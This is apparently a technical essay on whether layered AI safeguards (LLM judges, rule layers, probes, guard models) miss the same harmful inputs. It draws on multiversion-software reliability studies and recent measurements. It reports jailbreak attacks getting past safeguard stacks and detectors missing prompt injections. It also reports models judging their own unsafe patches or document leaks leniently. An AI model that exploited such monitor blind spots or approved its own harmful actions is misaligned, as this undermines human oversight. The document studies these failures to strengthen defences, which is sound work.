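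The effect matters even when hard inputs are rare. Eckhardt and Lee work through a case in which every programmer handles 99 per cent of inputs correctly, only a tenth of programmers fail on the hardest inputs, and a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, five programs would be enough to bring a majority vote below one failure in a billion, but under their model it takes 17. These figures are only illustrative, because they had no data on how difficult real inputs are. They also show that adding voters can make a wrong majority more likely, as happens on an input that 60 per cent of programmers get wrong. The same problem applies to a panel of AI validators that votes on an agent's commands.

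Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that requiring two teams to use different methods can, in principle, reduce shared failures, because cases that are hard for one method may be easy for the other. Suppose harmful cases come in two equally common kinds, and method A misses 18 per cent of the first kind and 2 per cent of the second, while method B does the reverse. Each method misses 10 per cent of cases overall, so if their failures were independent, both would miss a given case with probability 0.01. If their misses are independent only within each kind, that probability is 0.18 × 0.02 = 0.0036, nearly three times lower. Littlewood considers it unlikely that real methods will complement each other this well, though any difference in which cases are hard for them still helps.

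The theory describes averages over programs that might have been written. A company's two guards could overlap much more or much less than the average pair. The theory gives a reason to expect shared misses, but only counting them shows how many a particular pair has.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known count of shared failures. Students in senior and graduate classes wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program took simulated radar echoes, checked them against 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and answered questions about the specification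 by email to avoid giving unintended hints. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, six never failed, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times. If failures were independent, those rates predict that two or more programs would fail together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 threshold for rejecting independence.

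Version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936 inputs, fewer than one in 1,000. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20 failed on all of them too. An engineer who installed version 20 to guard against version 8's failures would have expected a risk reduction factor of over 1,000, based on version 20's overall failure rate, but the actual factor would have been 1. Version 24, also from Irvine, shared no failures with version 8. The engineer could not have known which of the two to pick from who wrote the programs or where.

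About half of the 45 faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment affected two or more programs. For example, some programmers had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as 0. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 of those inputs too. Knight and Leveson blame a weak grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the shared mistakes.

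Redundancy still helped. In figures Knight and Leveson published later, the average program failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs and the average group of three on 0.004 per cent, about 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on roughly 0.0001 per cent. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result covers only one problem, programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and mostly inexperienced programmers.

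### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, rejected the result, as did three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the critics at length, using passages that Knight and Leveson chose.

Critics mainly objected to the method, saying that classroom programmers working casually had not followed the proper N-version process and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. A later UCLA experiment with a stricter process found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that its six teams removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, and that UCLA had counted identical faults without testing whether failures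 coincided. Identical faults and coincident failures are different. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, four programs contained the same mistake about comparing angles, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs. Other programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated.

Knight and Leveson have better evidence from a replication. A NASA-led project produced 20 programs at four universities, using a method close to UCLA's, and ran them on 921,000 inputs. The group that analysed the failures included Kelly, one of the critics, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The critics reasonably conjectured that a more rigorous process would remove most shared faults, but according to Knight and Leveson, nobody had produced data to support this.

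Joseph also objected that when three programs give three different wrong answers, their disagreement at least reveals a problem, so a voting system fails only when the errors are similar. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no output when it needs one has failed too. Whoever is right about flight computers, Joseph's argument does not apply to guards. A classifier can be wrong about a harmful input only by calling it harmless, so two guards that miss the same case always give the same wrong answer.

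### What separate hardware and separate teams show

Engineers argue that a plant's protection layers are independent largely by pointing out that each has its own sensor, wiring, controller and valve. One company that British reviewers criticised after Buncefield had run two alarms through a single controller, a fault that a second controller would have fixed. The argument works because many hardware failures are local, such as a worn seal or a cut cable. But separate parts can still fail together. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

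Software fails because of design faults, not wear. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, these faults stay hidden in a program until the right input exposes them, and a copy of the program contains the same faults. A company that runs one classifier in two data centres, on separate power and networks, is protected against a power cut. But it has only one layer of protection against a harmful message that the classifier misclassifies, because both copies receive the same message and make the same mistake.

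Running the same software on separate machines can protect against some software failures. Tandem's fault-tolerant computers ran two copies slightly out of step and survived 82 per cent of software-caused failures, because many crashes depend on the momentary state of one machine. A classifier's misses do not depend on that state, but changing the input slightly might help. Ammann and Knight tried this on the programs from the 27-version experiment, and the chance that a program failed again ranged from 0 to 99 per cent, depending on the fault.

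Having separate teams build two safeguards is better evidence of independent failure than running them on separate machines, but it is still indirect. Littlewood and colleagues distinguish differences in how people build the versions, differences between the finished versions, and differences in when the versions fail. Only the last appears in the joint miss formula. Two classifiers from rival companies with different code differ in how they were built, but both learn their rules from examples of harm, and an ambiguous or cleverly disguised message is hard for both to classify. Two relief valves seldom share a difficulty like this, because excess pressure is not ambiguous or disguised.

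It is very hard for two guards that read the same input to meet the wording of IEC 61511, which asks for no potential for common cause failure. A company can, however, measure how often they fail together. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence between programs that almost never fail, but guards that miss one case in ten fail far more often than that. On 1,000 harmful cases, two such guards would both miss about 10 if their failures were independent and about 37 if the correlation between their misses (ρ) were 0.3. A modest test can detect that difference.

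Civil aviation's 1992 guidelines let a manufacturer offer diverse software in place of some standard assurance work, but only if it demonstrates the specific benefit it claims. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320 family but did not rely on that diversity to get the aircraft certified.

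## How often do guards miss the same cases?

Yang found only one earlier study, by Alotaibi and Ahmed, that had measured how often stacked AI safeguards fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards around a chat model while an automated attacker tried to get past them. Yang tested guards that screen a software agent's commands, with nobody trying to evade them.

### One rule layer and four judges

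Yang's guards decide whether an agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database or copying a password to a public site. One guard, from Yang's own project AgentTrust, is a set of 174 hand-written patterns that match text in the proposed action. The other four are judges, general-purpose language models that read the action and return a verdict. They are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. All five guards assessed the same 1,119 actions, which were written as test cases rather than recorded from real agents. The miss rates are based only on the 560 actions labelled as ones a guard should block.

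Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions (10.5 per cent). If their misses were independent, they would have missed about 6 of the same actions, but they missed 29. The rule layer missed 75 (13.4 per cent) and shared only 7 of those misses with Opus, close to the 8 expected if their misses were independent. Of the actions that Opus missed, Haiku also missed 49 per cent and the rule layer 12 per cent. The rule layer misses more than Haiku on its own, but it is a much better backup for Opus.

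Seven joint misses is a small count, consistent with a true joint miss rate anywhere between about 0.5 and 2.6 per cent. The count of 29 for the two judges is more reliable, and no plausible error would reduce it to 6.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang summarises each pair with a number he calls multiplication-equivalent layers. It is the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate, if each had the pair's average miss rate:

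n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For Haiku and Opus, n = ln(29/560) / ln(59/560) = 1.32, so the two judges together provide about as much protection as 1.3 independent ones. For Opus and the rule layer, the same calculation gives 2.06.

Two layers whose misses overlap as much as possible score n = 1 only if their miss rates are equal. Suppose one layer misses 10 per cent of cases and the other misses 50 per cent, including everything the first misses. The second layer adds no protection, but it raises the average miss rate g, so n is 1.54. Yang therefore reports a floor next to each result, which is the lowest n possible given the layers' miss rates.

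Under the table's strict count, a guard misses any dangerous action it does not block outright. The number of misses was 76 for Haiku, 61 for Opus, 107 for Sonnet, 55 for GPT-5.5 and 78 for the rule layer. The floors for these pairs are between 1.01 and 1.17.

| Pair | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses found | Equivalent layers | Joint misses if "review" counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
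| Haiku and Opus | 8 | 35 | 1.32 | 29 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 12 | 53 | 1.22 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 7 | 31 | 1.34 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 11 | 32 | 1.44 | 5 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 8 | 10 | 1.88 | 2 |
| Rules and Haiku | 11 | 14 | 1.86 | 9 |
| Rules and Opus | 8 | 7 | 2.09 | 7 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 15 | 14 | 2.03 | 10 |

Adding judges helps only gradually, and all four together are worth 1.65 independent layers. Yang also collected the three Anthropic judges' verdicts again with the model versions fixed. Some individual miss rates changed a lot, but judge pairs were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers and rule pairs 1.88 to 2.18.

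### Do judges from different vendors help?

Yang's results don't clearly show that judges from different vendors are more independent than judges from the same vendor. In his main results, pairs that include GPT-5.5 scored 1.34 to 1.44, slightly higher than pairs of Anthropic models, which scored 1.22 to 1.32. But Yang took the GPT-5.5 verdicts from an archive with no record of the model version or settings, so he cannot tell whether the vendor explains the gap. He then added a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, and logged every call. On the 431 dangerous actions it judged, its pairs with the other four judges scored 1.26 to 1.34, about the same as pairs of Anthropic models. Its pair with the rule layer scored 1.83.

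Studies of judges on other kinds of work find a small benefit from using different model families. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judge configurations that check labels for online shopping data. The errors of two judges had a correlation of 0.53 if they were from the same model family and 0.34 if they were not. For two guards that each miss 10 per cent of cases, the joint miss formula gives joint miss rates of 5.8 and 4.1 per cent at those correlations. Changing the family would remove about a third of the excess over the 1 per cent expected if the guards were independent.

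*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges on a general judging task. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. The study converts the correlation ρ into a number of effective votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which gives 2.18 for the nine judges. As n grows, this formula approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.39 no number of judges would provide more than about 2.6 effective votes.

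Effective votes apply to a panel that decides by majority, and multiplication-equivalent layers apply to a stack in which any one guard can block, so the two numbers are not interchangeable. Both grow much more slowly than the number of judges.

### The rule layer in an unfamiliar domain

Yang's 560 dangerous actions come from three collections, and the rule layer's overall miss rate of 13.4 per cent averages very different results.

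| Collection | Dangerous actions | Rule layer's misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust's own benchmark, used to tune the rules | 129 | 8 | 6.2% |
| Second collection by the same project | 344 | 21 | 6.1% |
| Held-out collection on cloud services, databases and similar systems | 87 | 46 | 52.9% |

The project team had added rules whenever an action in the second collection exposed a gap, so the low rates apply to actions the team had already used to write the rules. The held-out collection is the fairer test, but it may still make the guards look better than they are, because Yang left out ambiguous cases by keeping only actions on which a human annotator agreed with the original label.

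Even a fully independent rule layer lets through about half of what its partner misses in a domain where the rule layer itself misses 53 per cent of dangerous actions. In all 12 of Yang's comparisons on the second collection, a rule layer with a judge let through fewer dangerous actions than two judges did. On the held-out collection, it did better in only one of the 12.

Yang also ran the guards on 558 risky shell commands from another research team. Every guard missed most of them. The rule layer missed 431, and the judges each missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 means that the guards always fail together and 1 means that they fail independently, pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The pairs with the rule layer still scored higher, but they had scored 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own collections, so the rule layer looks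 far less independent on commands that its writers did not have in mind.

Improving a guard doesn't always improve the stack. Yang added a package of cloud rules that cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent on the strict count, but at least one judge in every set of three had already caught each extra action the package stopped. The basic rule layer caught 17 to 28 of the actions that got past three judges, depending on which three, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. A crude blocklist that missed 85.7 per cent of all dangerous actions caught two or three of those that got past three judges.

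Malware detectors show a similar pattern. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) compares tools that look for malicious code in NPM, a public library of software packages. Two different classifiers that used the same 140 features missed almost identical packages, and combining them gained nothing. Pairs that used different methods usually did better, but missing different packages was not enough to make a pair useful. GuardDog and Packj use different methods and often disagreed. Adding Packj to GuardDog caught 665 more malicious packages but also raised 6,015 false alarms, which cut the share of flagged packages that were malicious from 97 per cent to half.

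### What counts as a miss

Yang's guards could return "review", which passes the action to a human, instead of "block". GPT-5.5 did this on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, the other judges on 2 to 17 each, and the rule layer on 3. GPT-5.5 misses 8 actions (1.4 per cent) if "review" counts as a catch, which makes it easily the most accurate guard, but 55 (9.8 per cent) if "review" counts as a miss, which is ordinary among the guards.

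The joint counts change just as much. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet share 5 misses on the lenient count and 32 on the strict one. Yang lists five conclusions that depend on which count is used, and the lenient count favoured GPT-5.5 in all five. They include GPT-5.5's own miss rate and its correlation with the other judges, which rises from between 0.15 and 0.25 on the lenient count to at least 0.33 on the strict one. The apparent advantage of mixing vendors also halves on the strict count. As a fourth judge, GPT-5.5 adds 21 catches on the lenient count but only 13 on the strict one, because the other 8 were requests for review.

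The lenient count suits a system that holds the action until a competent reviewer decides. Yang had no reviewers, so he could not measure how many of those 47 actions a person would have stopped. Without that figure, the strict count is safer for a stack that has no human reviewer.

### A failed test of independence

Failing to find a correlation between the rule layer and a judge doesn't show that there is none, because a moderate correlation could easily go unnoticed with only a few joint misses. Yang therefore planned a test that would let him claim independence if the data were good enough.

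The test used the odds ratio, which compares the odds that a judge misses an action the rule layer missed with the odds that it misses an action the rule layer caught. A ratio of 1 means no association. Yang decided in advance to accept independence if the 90 per cent confidence interval lay entirely between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs of rule layer and judge passed. For three pairs, the interval would have been too wide to pass even if the ratio had been 1. The interval for GPT-5.5, one of these three, ran from 0.31 to 10.02. The pair with Sonnet had enough data, but its interval, 0.36 to 1.35, extended below 0.5.

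All four rule pairs passed a looser test, which required only a correlation below 0.30. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, two judges with an odds ratio of 8.5, also passed, so Yang rejected the test because it did not separate independent guards from dependent ones. He concludes that he detected no coupling between rules and judges but did not establish the independence that LOPA requires. His figures are good evidence against treating two judges as independent. They are promising but incomplete evidence for treating a rule layer and a judge as independent, and they don't cover an attacker who knows the rules.

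### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards on two open-weight chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, with 100 harmful requests and three runs of each attack. Two of the safeguards are filters that look for statistically unusual text. Two are probes, small classifiers that read the guarded model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The other three are a separate guard model, an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse, and a step that has the model answer several altered copies of a prompt and returns a majority response.

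They distinguish three quantities that people tend to confuse. The request-level quantity is how often an attacker who works on each safeguard separately succeeds on the same harmful requests, perhaps with different wording each time. The prompt-level quantity is how often both safeguards let the same text through, and the joint miss formula needs this one. The stack-level quantity is how often an attacker gets through when all the safeguards are running together, which is what a company wants to know.

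Correlations across requests are hard to interpret because they can be high even with no safeguard in place. Without one, the attack succeeded on about 74 per cent of requests to Vicuna, and repeated runs of the same attack had an average correlation of 0.62. That correlation has to come from the attack, the requests and the program that graded the answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed then compared the 15 pairs of safeguards that leave out the guard model, which blocked nearly everything. The correlations for these pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was only 0.026 above the 0.62 baseline, and the baseline varied by more than that between runs.

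Much of the overlap arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's account of programs that fail on the same hard inputs. These differences between requests account for 71 or 83 per cent of the association between safeguards on Vicuna, depending on the method of calculation. The method that gives 71 per cent on Vicuna gives 34 per cent on Llama-2, which refuses far more. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges range from 32 to 62 per cent, so an analyst cannot assume that one system's figure applies to another.

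Safeguards whose failures are correlated no more than the baseline are not necessarily independent, but the experiment gives no grounds for attributing their shared failures to the choice of safeguards. LOPA depends on how often the layers fail together, whatever the reason, because a request that gets past both does the same harm. The reason matters for fixing the problem. If the requests are easy because the guarded model answers them readily, replacing one safeguard with another may help less than improving the model.

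When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts on Vicuna, four blocked almost nothing. One filter and one probe blocked no prompts, so their results were identical to each other and to having no safeguard. The guard model blocked 786. On Llama-2, a probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but hardly changed how often harmful answers got out, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. In LOPA's terms those prompts were not demands, so the 64 per cent block rate would have badly overstated the probe's value.

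### The assembled stack lets more through

A company that has tested each safeguard separately can estimate the stack's miss rate by counting the requests that every safeguard missed. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with the result of attacking the assembled stack.

| Stack | Estimate from separate tests | Assembled stack | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
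| Vicuna, six without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Vicuna, the two filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Vicuna, the two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Llama-2, six without the guard model | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

The estimate was too low in every row, though the difference for all seven safeguards is too small to be meaningful. On Vicuna, the six safeguards other than the guard model should have improved on the best single one by 17.4 percentage points, but the actual improvement was 7.4. On Llama-2, the estimate was a fourfold reduction, but the six together did no better than the best one alone.

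Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards. The added instruction and the majority step change what the guarded model processes, so a probe in the assembled stack reads different activations than it did when tested alone.

Chance probably contributes too. The attack does not succeed on the same requests each time, so requiring it to succeed in two runs lowers the count even if the safeguards do nothing. With a success rate of 74 per cent and a correlation of 0.62 between runs, the joint miss formula gives 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67 per cent. Two runs against an unprotected model would therefore look as if a safeguard had cut harmful answers from 74 to 67 per cent. The 65 per cent estimate for the two filters, which stopped almost nothing, was calculated in the same way.

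The assembled stack also refused more harmless prompts than separate tests predicted. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them, but the assembled stack refused 83. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398, a rate few companies would accept.

The guard model's strong result depended on the attack. It let through 3 per cent of attempts by one automated attacker and 19 per cent by another that used about a thirtieth of the search effort. Its miss rate therefore means little without a description of the attacker.

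Both target models date from 2023 and are small by current standards, and all the attacks were single messages. The method is also less useful when the safeguards work well. All seven together let nothing through in 300 attempts on Llama-2, which left no joint failures to count. Testing a strong stack this way would require far more attempts or a better attacker.

### Requests that the guarded model answers

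None of the comparisons so far gives a guard's conditional miss rate, which is the share of the guarded model's own failures that the guard also misses. The closest measurement is in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), which covers four guards and 647 harmful requests, each in three versions that range from soft to blunt wording. In the softest wording, the model refused 307 requests and answered 340. The best guard missed 45 per cent of those 340, and the worst, Llama Guard 3, missed 96 per cent.

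Llama Guard 3 flagged 15 per cent of all 647 soft requests, which implies that it caught about 27 per cent of those that the model refused. At every level of wording, all four guards caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones, so they were weakest on the requests that a company buys them to catch. Setting the guards to raise more false alarms narrowed the gap, but with false alarms on 10 per cent of harmless requests, the average guard was still 1.7 times as likely to catch a refused request as an answered one.

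*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found a different pattern in detectors for prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. Attacks that two production detectors missed succeeded 39 to 44 per cent of the time, and attacks that they caught would have succeeded 37 to 46 per cent of the time. The detectors' misses were therefore almost independent of the model's failures. But the detectors were still poor protection, because they missed most attacks of every kind, including 53 to 68 per cent of the successful ones.

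When a guard screens prompts before the model, a record of what it blocked can mislead because the model never saw those prompts. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) puts the text guard WildGuard in front of two models and counts who produced each refusal. In one arrangement, the guard blocked 28 of 100 prompts and the model refused another 34. When the guard received a different version of the input, it blocked 98 and the model refused 1. The guard's share of refusals rose from 45 to 99 per cent, but the model might well have refused many of those 98 prompts itself. Measuring how much harm the guard prevented requires a run without it.

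Probes on the guarded model can look better than the model's own refusals without adding much independent information. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 ways of reading activations across 15 models. Readings taken just before the reply caught 44 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 32 per cent for the models' own refusals at the same false alarm rate. The gain tended to follow the model's decision to refuse, and part of it came from refusals that the automatic scoring had missed. Readings taken at the end of the user's instruction were largely independent of that decision but less accurate.

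Other work finds that adding a probe improves on a separate classifier alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports that combining the two can resist attacks better than either alone. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also finds that the combination beats either method, even when the separate classifier is the weaker of the two. These gains show that the two guards do not miss exactly the same cases. However, they do not give a joint miss rate or show how often the guards fail when the guarded model does.

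All these counts use prompts or actions that researchers assembled for a test. In Yang's study, even the dangerous commands were written for the test, so the results cannot show how the guards would do on a working agent's mistakes. A better sample would be a deployed model's confirmed failures, collected regardless of whether the guard caught them. If a company finds failures only through the guard's flags, the sample contains only failures the guard caught, and the guard's conditional miss rate comes out as zero.

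## Does sharing data, architecture or weights cost a classifier its independence?

Guards on AI models often share a lot with the models they guard. A developer can build a guard from a language model it already owns, have a model write the training examples, and run everything on the same servers. LOPA requires a layer to be independent of the initiating event, which here is the guarded model's own failure, so each shared component is a possible common cause of failure.

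The table lists the kinds of sharing, closest first. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that follows, using selected examples.

| What the two share | Example | How a failure could carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model judges its own answer, or a probe reads its activations | If the model doesn't register a request as harmful, the guard has nothing to detect |
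| Base model | The developer fine-tunes both from one pretrained model | Both keep weaknesses from pretraining that fine-tuning leaves in place |
| Labels or synthetic examples | The guarded model or a sibling writes the guard's training data | The guard learns the labeller's mistakes and never sees the harms it left out |
| Pretraining data | Both learned from the public web | Both pick up the same gaps and false associations |
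| Written policy or rubric | One document defines harm for both | Both allow a harm that the document omits |
| Architecture | Both use the same network design | Both may mishandle the same unusual inputs |
| Vendor or serving system | One company runs both on the same software | A bad update or a formatting bug affects both at once |

The table's order does not reflect how much damage a fault does. A bad update is at the bottom, but it could disable both the model and its guard.

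### The same weights

Some coding agents already review their own work before anyone merges it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one task, a model wrote a patch for a software bug and rated its correctness, and the researchers ran the project's tests to check whether the patch worked. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one.

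When a model rated its own patch, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the rating came as a follow-up question, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for patches that didn't work. In a test with unsafe code, judging its own work in the same conversation made a model five times more likely to approve the patch. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

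Telling the model who had written the patch typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. Giving it more room to reason did not reliably help either. The bias came from the model's own earlier turn in the conversation and was much weaker when a model rated someone else's work. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, kept an AUROC of 0.99 on another model's patches under the same question formats. A developer who tests a self-checking agent on ready-made examples would therefore miss the problem.

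Khullar and colleagues distinguish this from self-preference, in which a model favours its own text over alternatives. They summarise earlier studies which found that GPT-4 can recognise its own writing and tends to prefer it, and that the preference extends to models of similar design. One explanation is that models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, which includes their own.

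The fresh-conversation result is encouraging for shared weights. A model that failed to write a correct patch could still recognise a wrong one, because the two tasks are different. But AUROC is not a miss rate, and the tasks were short and simple. The result also may not carry over to harmful requests, where the model and the guard can both mistake the request for a harmless one.

Probes provide evidence on that case. A linear probe scores each token (a word or piece of a word) by multiplying the guarded model's activations at that token by learned weights. The basic version in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google's study of probes for its own models, averages those scores over the whole text. The probe has very little capacity of its own, so it depends on the guarded model's activations to represent harm.

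*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* tested two probes and a related method, Latent Guard, on the 340 softly worded requests that the guarded model answered. These methods missed 76 to 79 per cent of the requests. Three of the four outside guards missed fewer at the same false alarm rate, so reading the model's activations gave no advantage over the better outside guards.

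The study then measured how strongly the model's activations indicated harm, in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Requests that the model refused scored between 3.1 and 4.9, and those it answered scored between 1.2 and 1.5. Latent Guard's threshold was 2.1, so it missed most of the requests that the model answered. The model had answered them largely because its activations indicated little harm, and Latent Guard, which relies on the same activations, missed them for the same reason.

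Qwen3Guard, one of the outside guards, had the same problem despite its separate weights. Its internal harm reading also fell as the wording softened. When the researcher adjusted its activations to resemble those for bluntly worded requests, without changing the text, it flagged 100 per cent of the answered requests, up from 26 per cent. The guard and the model had both learned to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm.

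### The same pretraining run

Testing how a shared base model affects independence requires varying the base and holding everything else constant. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 small models of one architecture. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then gave each model the same safety training in two separate runs. They measured how often each of the resulting models complied with each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get past a model's refusals, and correlated the results for pairs of models.

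| What the two models share | Correlation of failures across prompts |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 |
| Data only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.173, while sharing only the data raised it by 0.032. Sharing a pretraining run had the larger effect on all 25 datasets. When the researchers repeated a pretraining run on their own machines, using the same random seed barely made the new model's failures more like the original's than using a different seed did. The larger increase therefore comes from sharing the trained weights, since repeating the same training process produces a model with partly different weaknesses.

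The correlation is high even in the bottom row. Those models still had the same architecture and safety training, and some prompts are easy or hard for almost any model, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. On a subset of prompts, the researchers subtracted the general effect of each prompt's components, which widened the gap between sharing a run and sharing only data from 0.21 to 0.53.

These figures describe models' refusals, not guards' verdicts. A guard fine-tuned to classify text would probably differ from the guarded model more than the models in each pair differed from each other, so 0.984 is likely too high for a guard built on the guarded model's base. The models were also small (1 billion parameters or fewer). Still, the result suggests that a developer gains more independence by starting the guard from a different pretraining run than by repeating the fine-tuning.

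### Labels, synthetic data and the written policy

A guard can inherit mistakes from a model with entirely different weights if that model labelled the guard's training data. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how many of the labeller's errors the trained model repeats. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, they trained larger models on labels from smaller ones and, for comparison, trained them separately on correct labels.

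The labeller got some test cases wrong that the larger model got right after training on correct labels. When trained on the labeller's answers instead, the larger model got 72 per cent of these cases right. Some of the 28 per cent it got wrong may be due to ordinary variation between training runs rather than errors inherited from the labeller.

Training on another model's labels helped more when the two models made different mistakes. The correlation between the models' similarity and the gain from training was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. This is a reason not to train a guard on labels from the model it guards or a close relative. Developers do use related models for feedback, though. Dung and Mai describe training in which one AI scores another's answers against a written set of rules, often called a constitution, and they note that this works even when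 both start from the same model. Here "works" means that the trained model improves, which is not evidence that the two models fail on different cases.

A shared constitution causes a simpler kind of common failure. If it lists chemical weapons but omits some dangerous laboratory technique, the model learns to answer questions about the technique and the guard learns to let the answers through. Random testing against the same constitution won't find the gap, because the test labels come from it too. None of the studies of correlated errors described here varied the rubric while keeping the models fixed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

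### Models from different companies

Buying a guard from another company removes the shared weights, but much of the training data and the general design may still be the same. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard.

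On Helm, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to this agreement.

| Feature of the pair | Added agreement, Hugging Face | Added agreement, Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
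| Same architecture | 7.6 points | Not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

The last row sums three regression coefficients. On Helm, accuracy matters about six times as much as sharing a vendor, so two strong models from different vendors can have more in common than two mediocre models from the same vendor. The architecture figure may partly reflect shared weights, because many open models with the same architecture are fine-tuned versions of one another.

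Models from different companies can also have an undisclosed relationship. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A customer who bought one to guard the other could have assumed they were independent because they came from different vendors.

These agreement figures measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They can't be used in the joint miss formula because they don't measure how often both are wrong. They are evidence that the models' errors have common sources, which makes joint misses more likely, but they can't be used to estimate how many to expect.

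The similarity score from Goel and colleagues is closer to what LOPA needs. It takes how often two models agree, subtracts the agreement expected by chance at their accuracies, and divides by the largest possible excess:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two guards that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree by chance on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent of cases. If they actually agree on 87.4 per cent, the score is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could be, 0.054 / 0.18 = 0.3. For yes-or-no verdicts and equal error rates, the score equals ρ in the joint miss formula. The full version also uses the probabilities models assign to each answer.

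Across 130 models, the similarity score between models from different developers rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise, and a preliminary check suggested that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, may not be enough to reduce similarity. If this trend continues, a classifier from another developer will become less independent of the model it guards as both improve.

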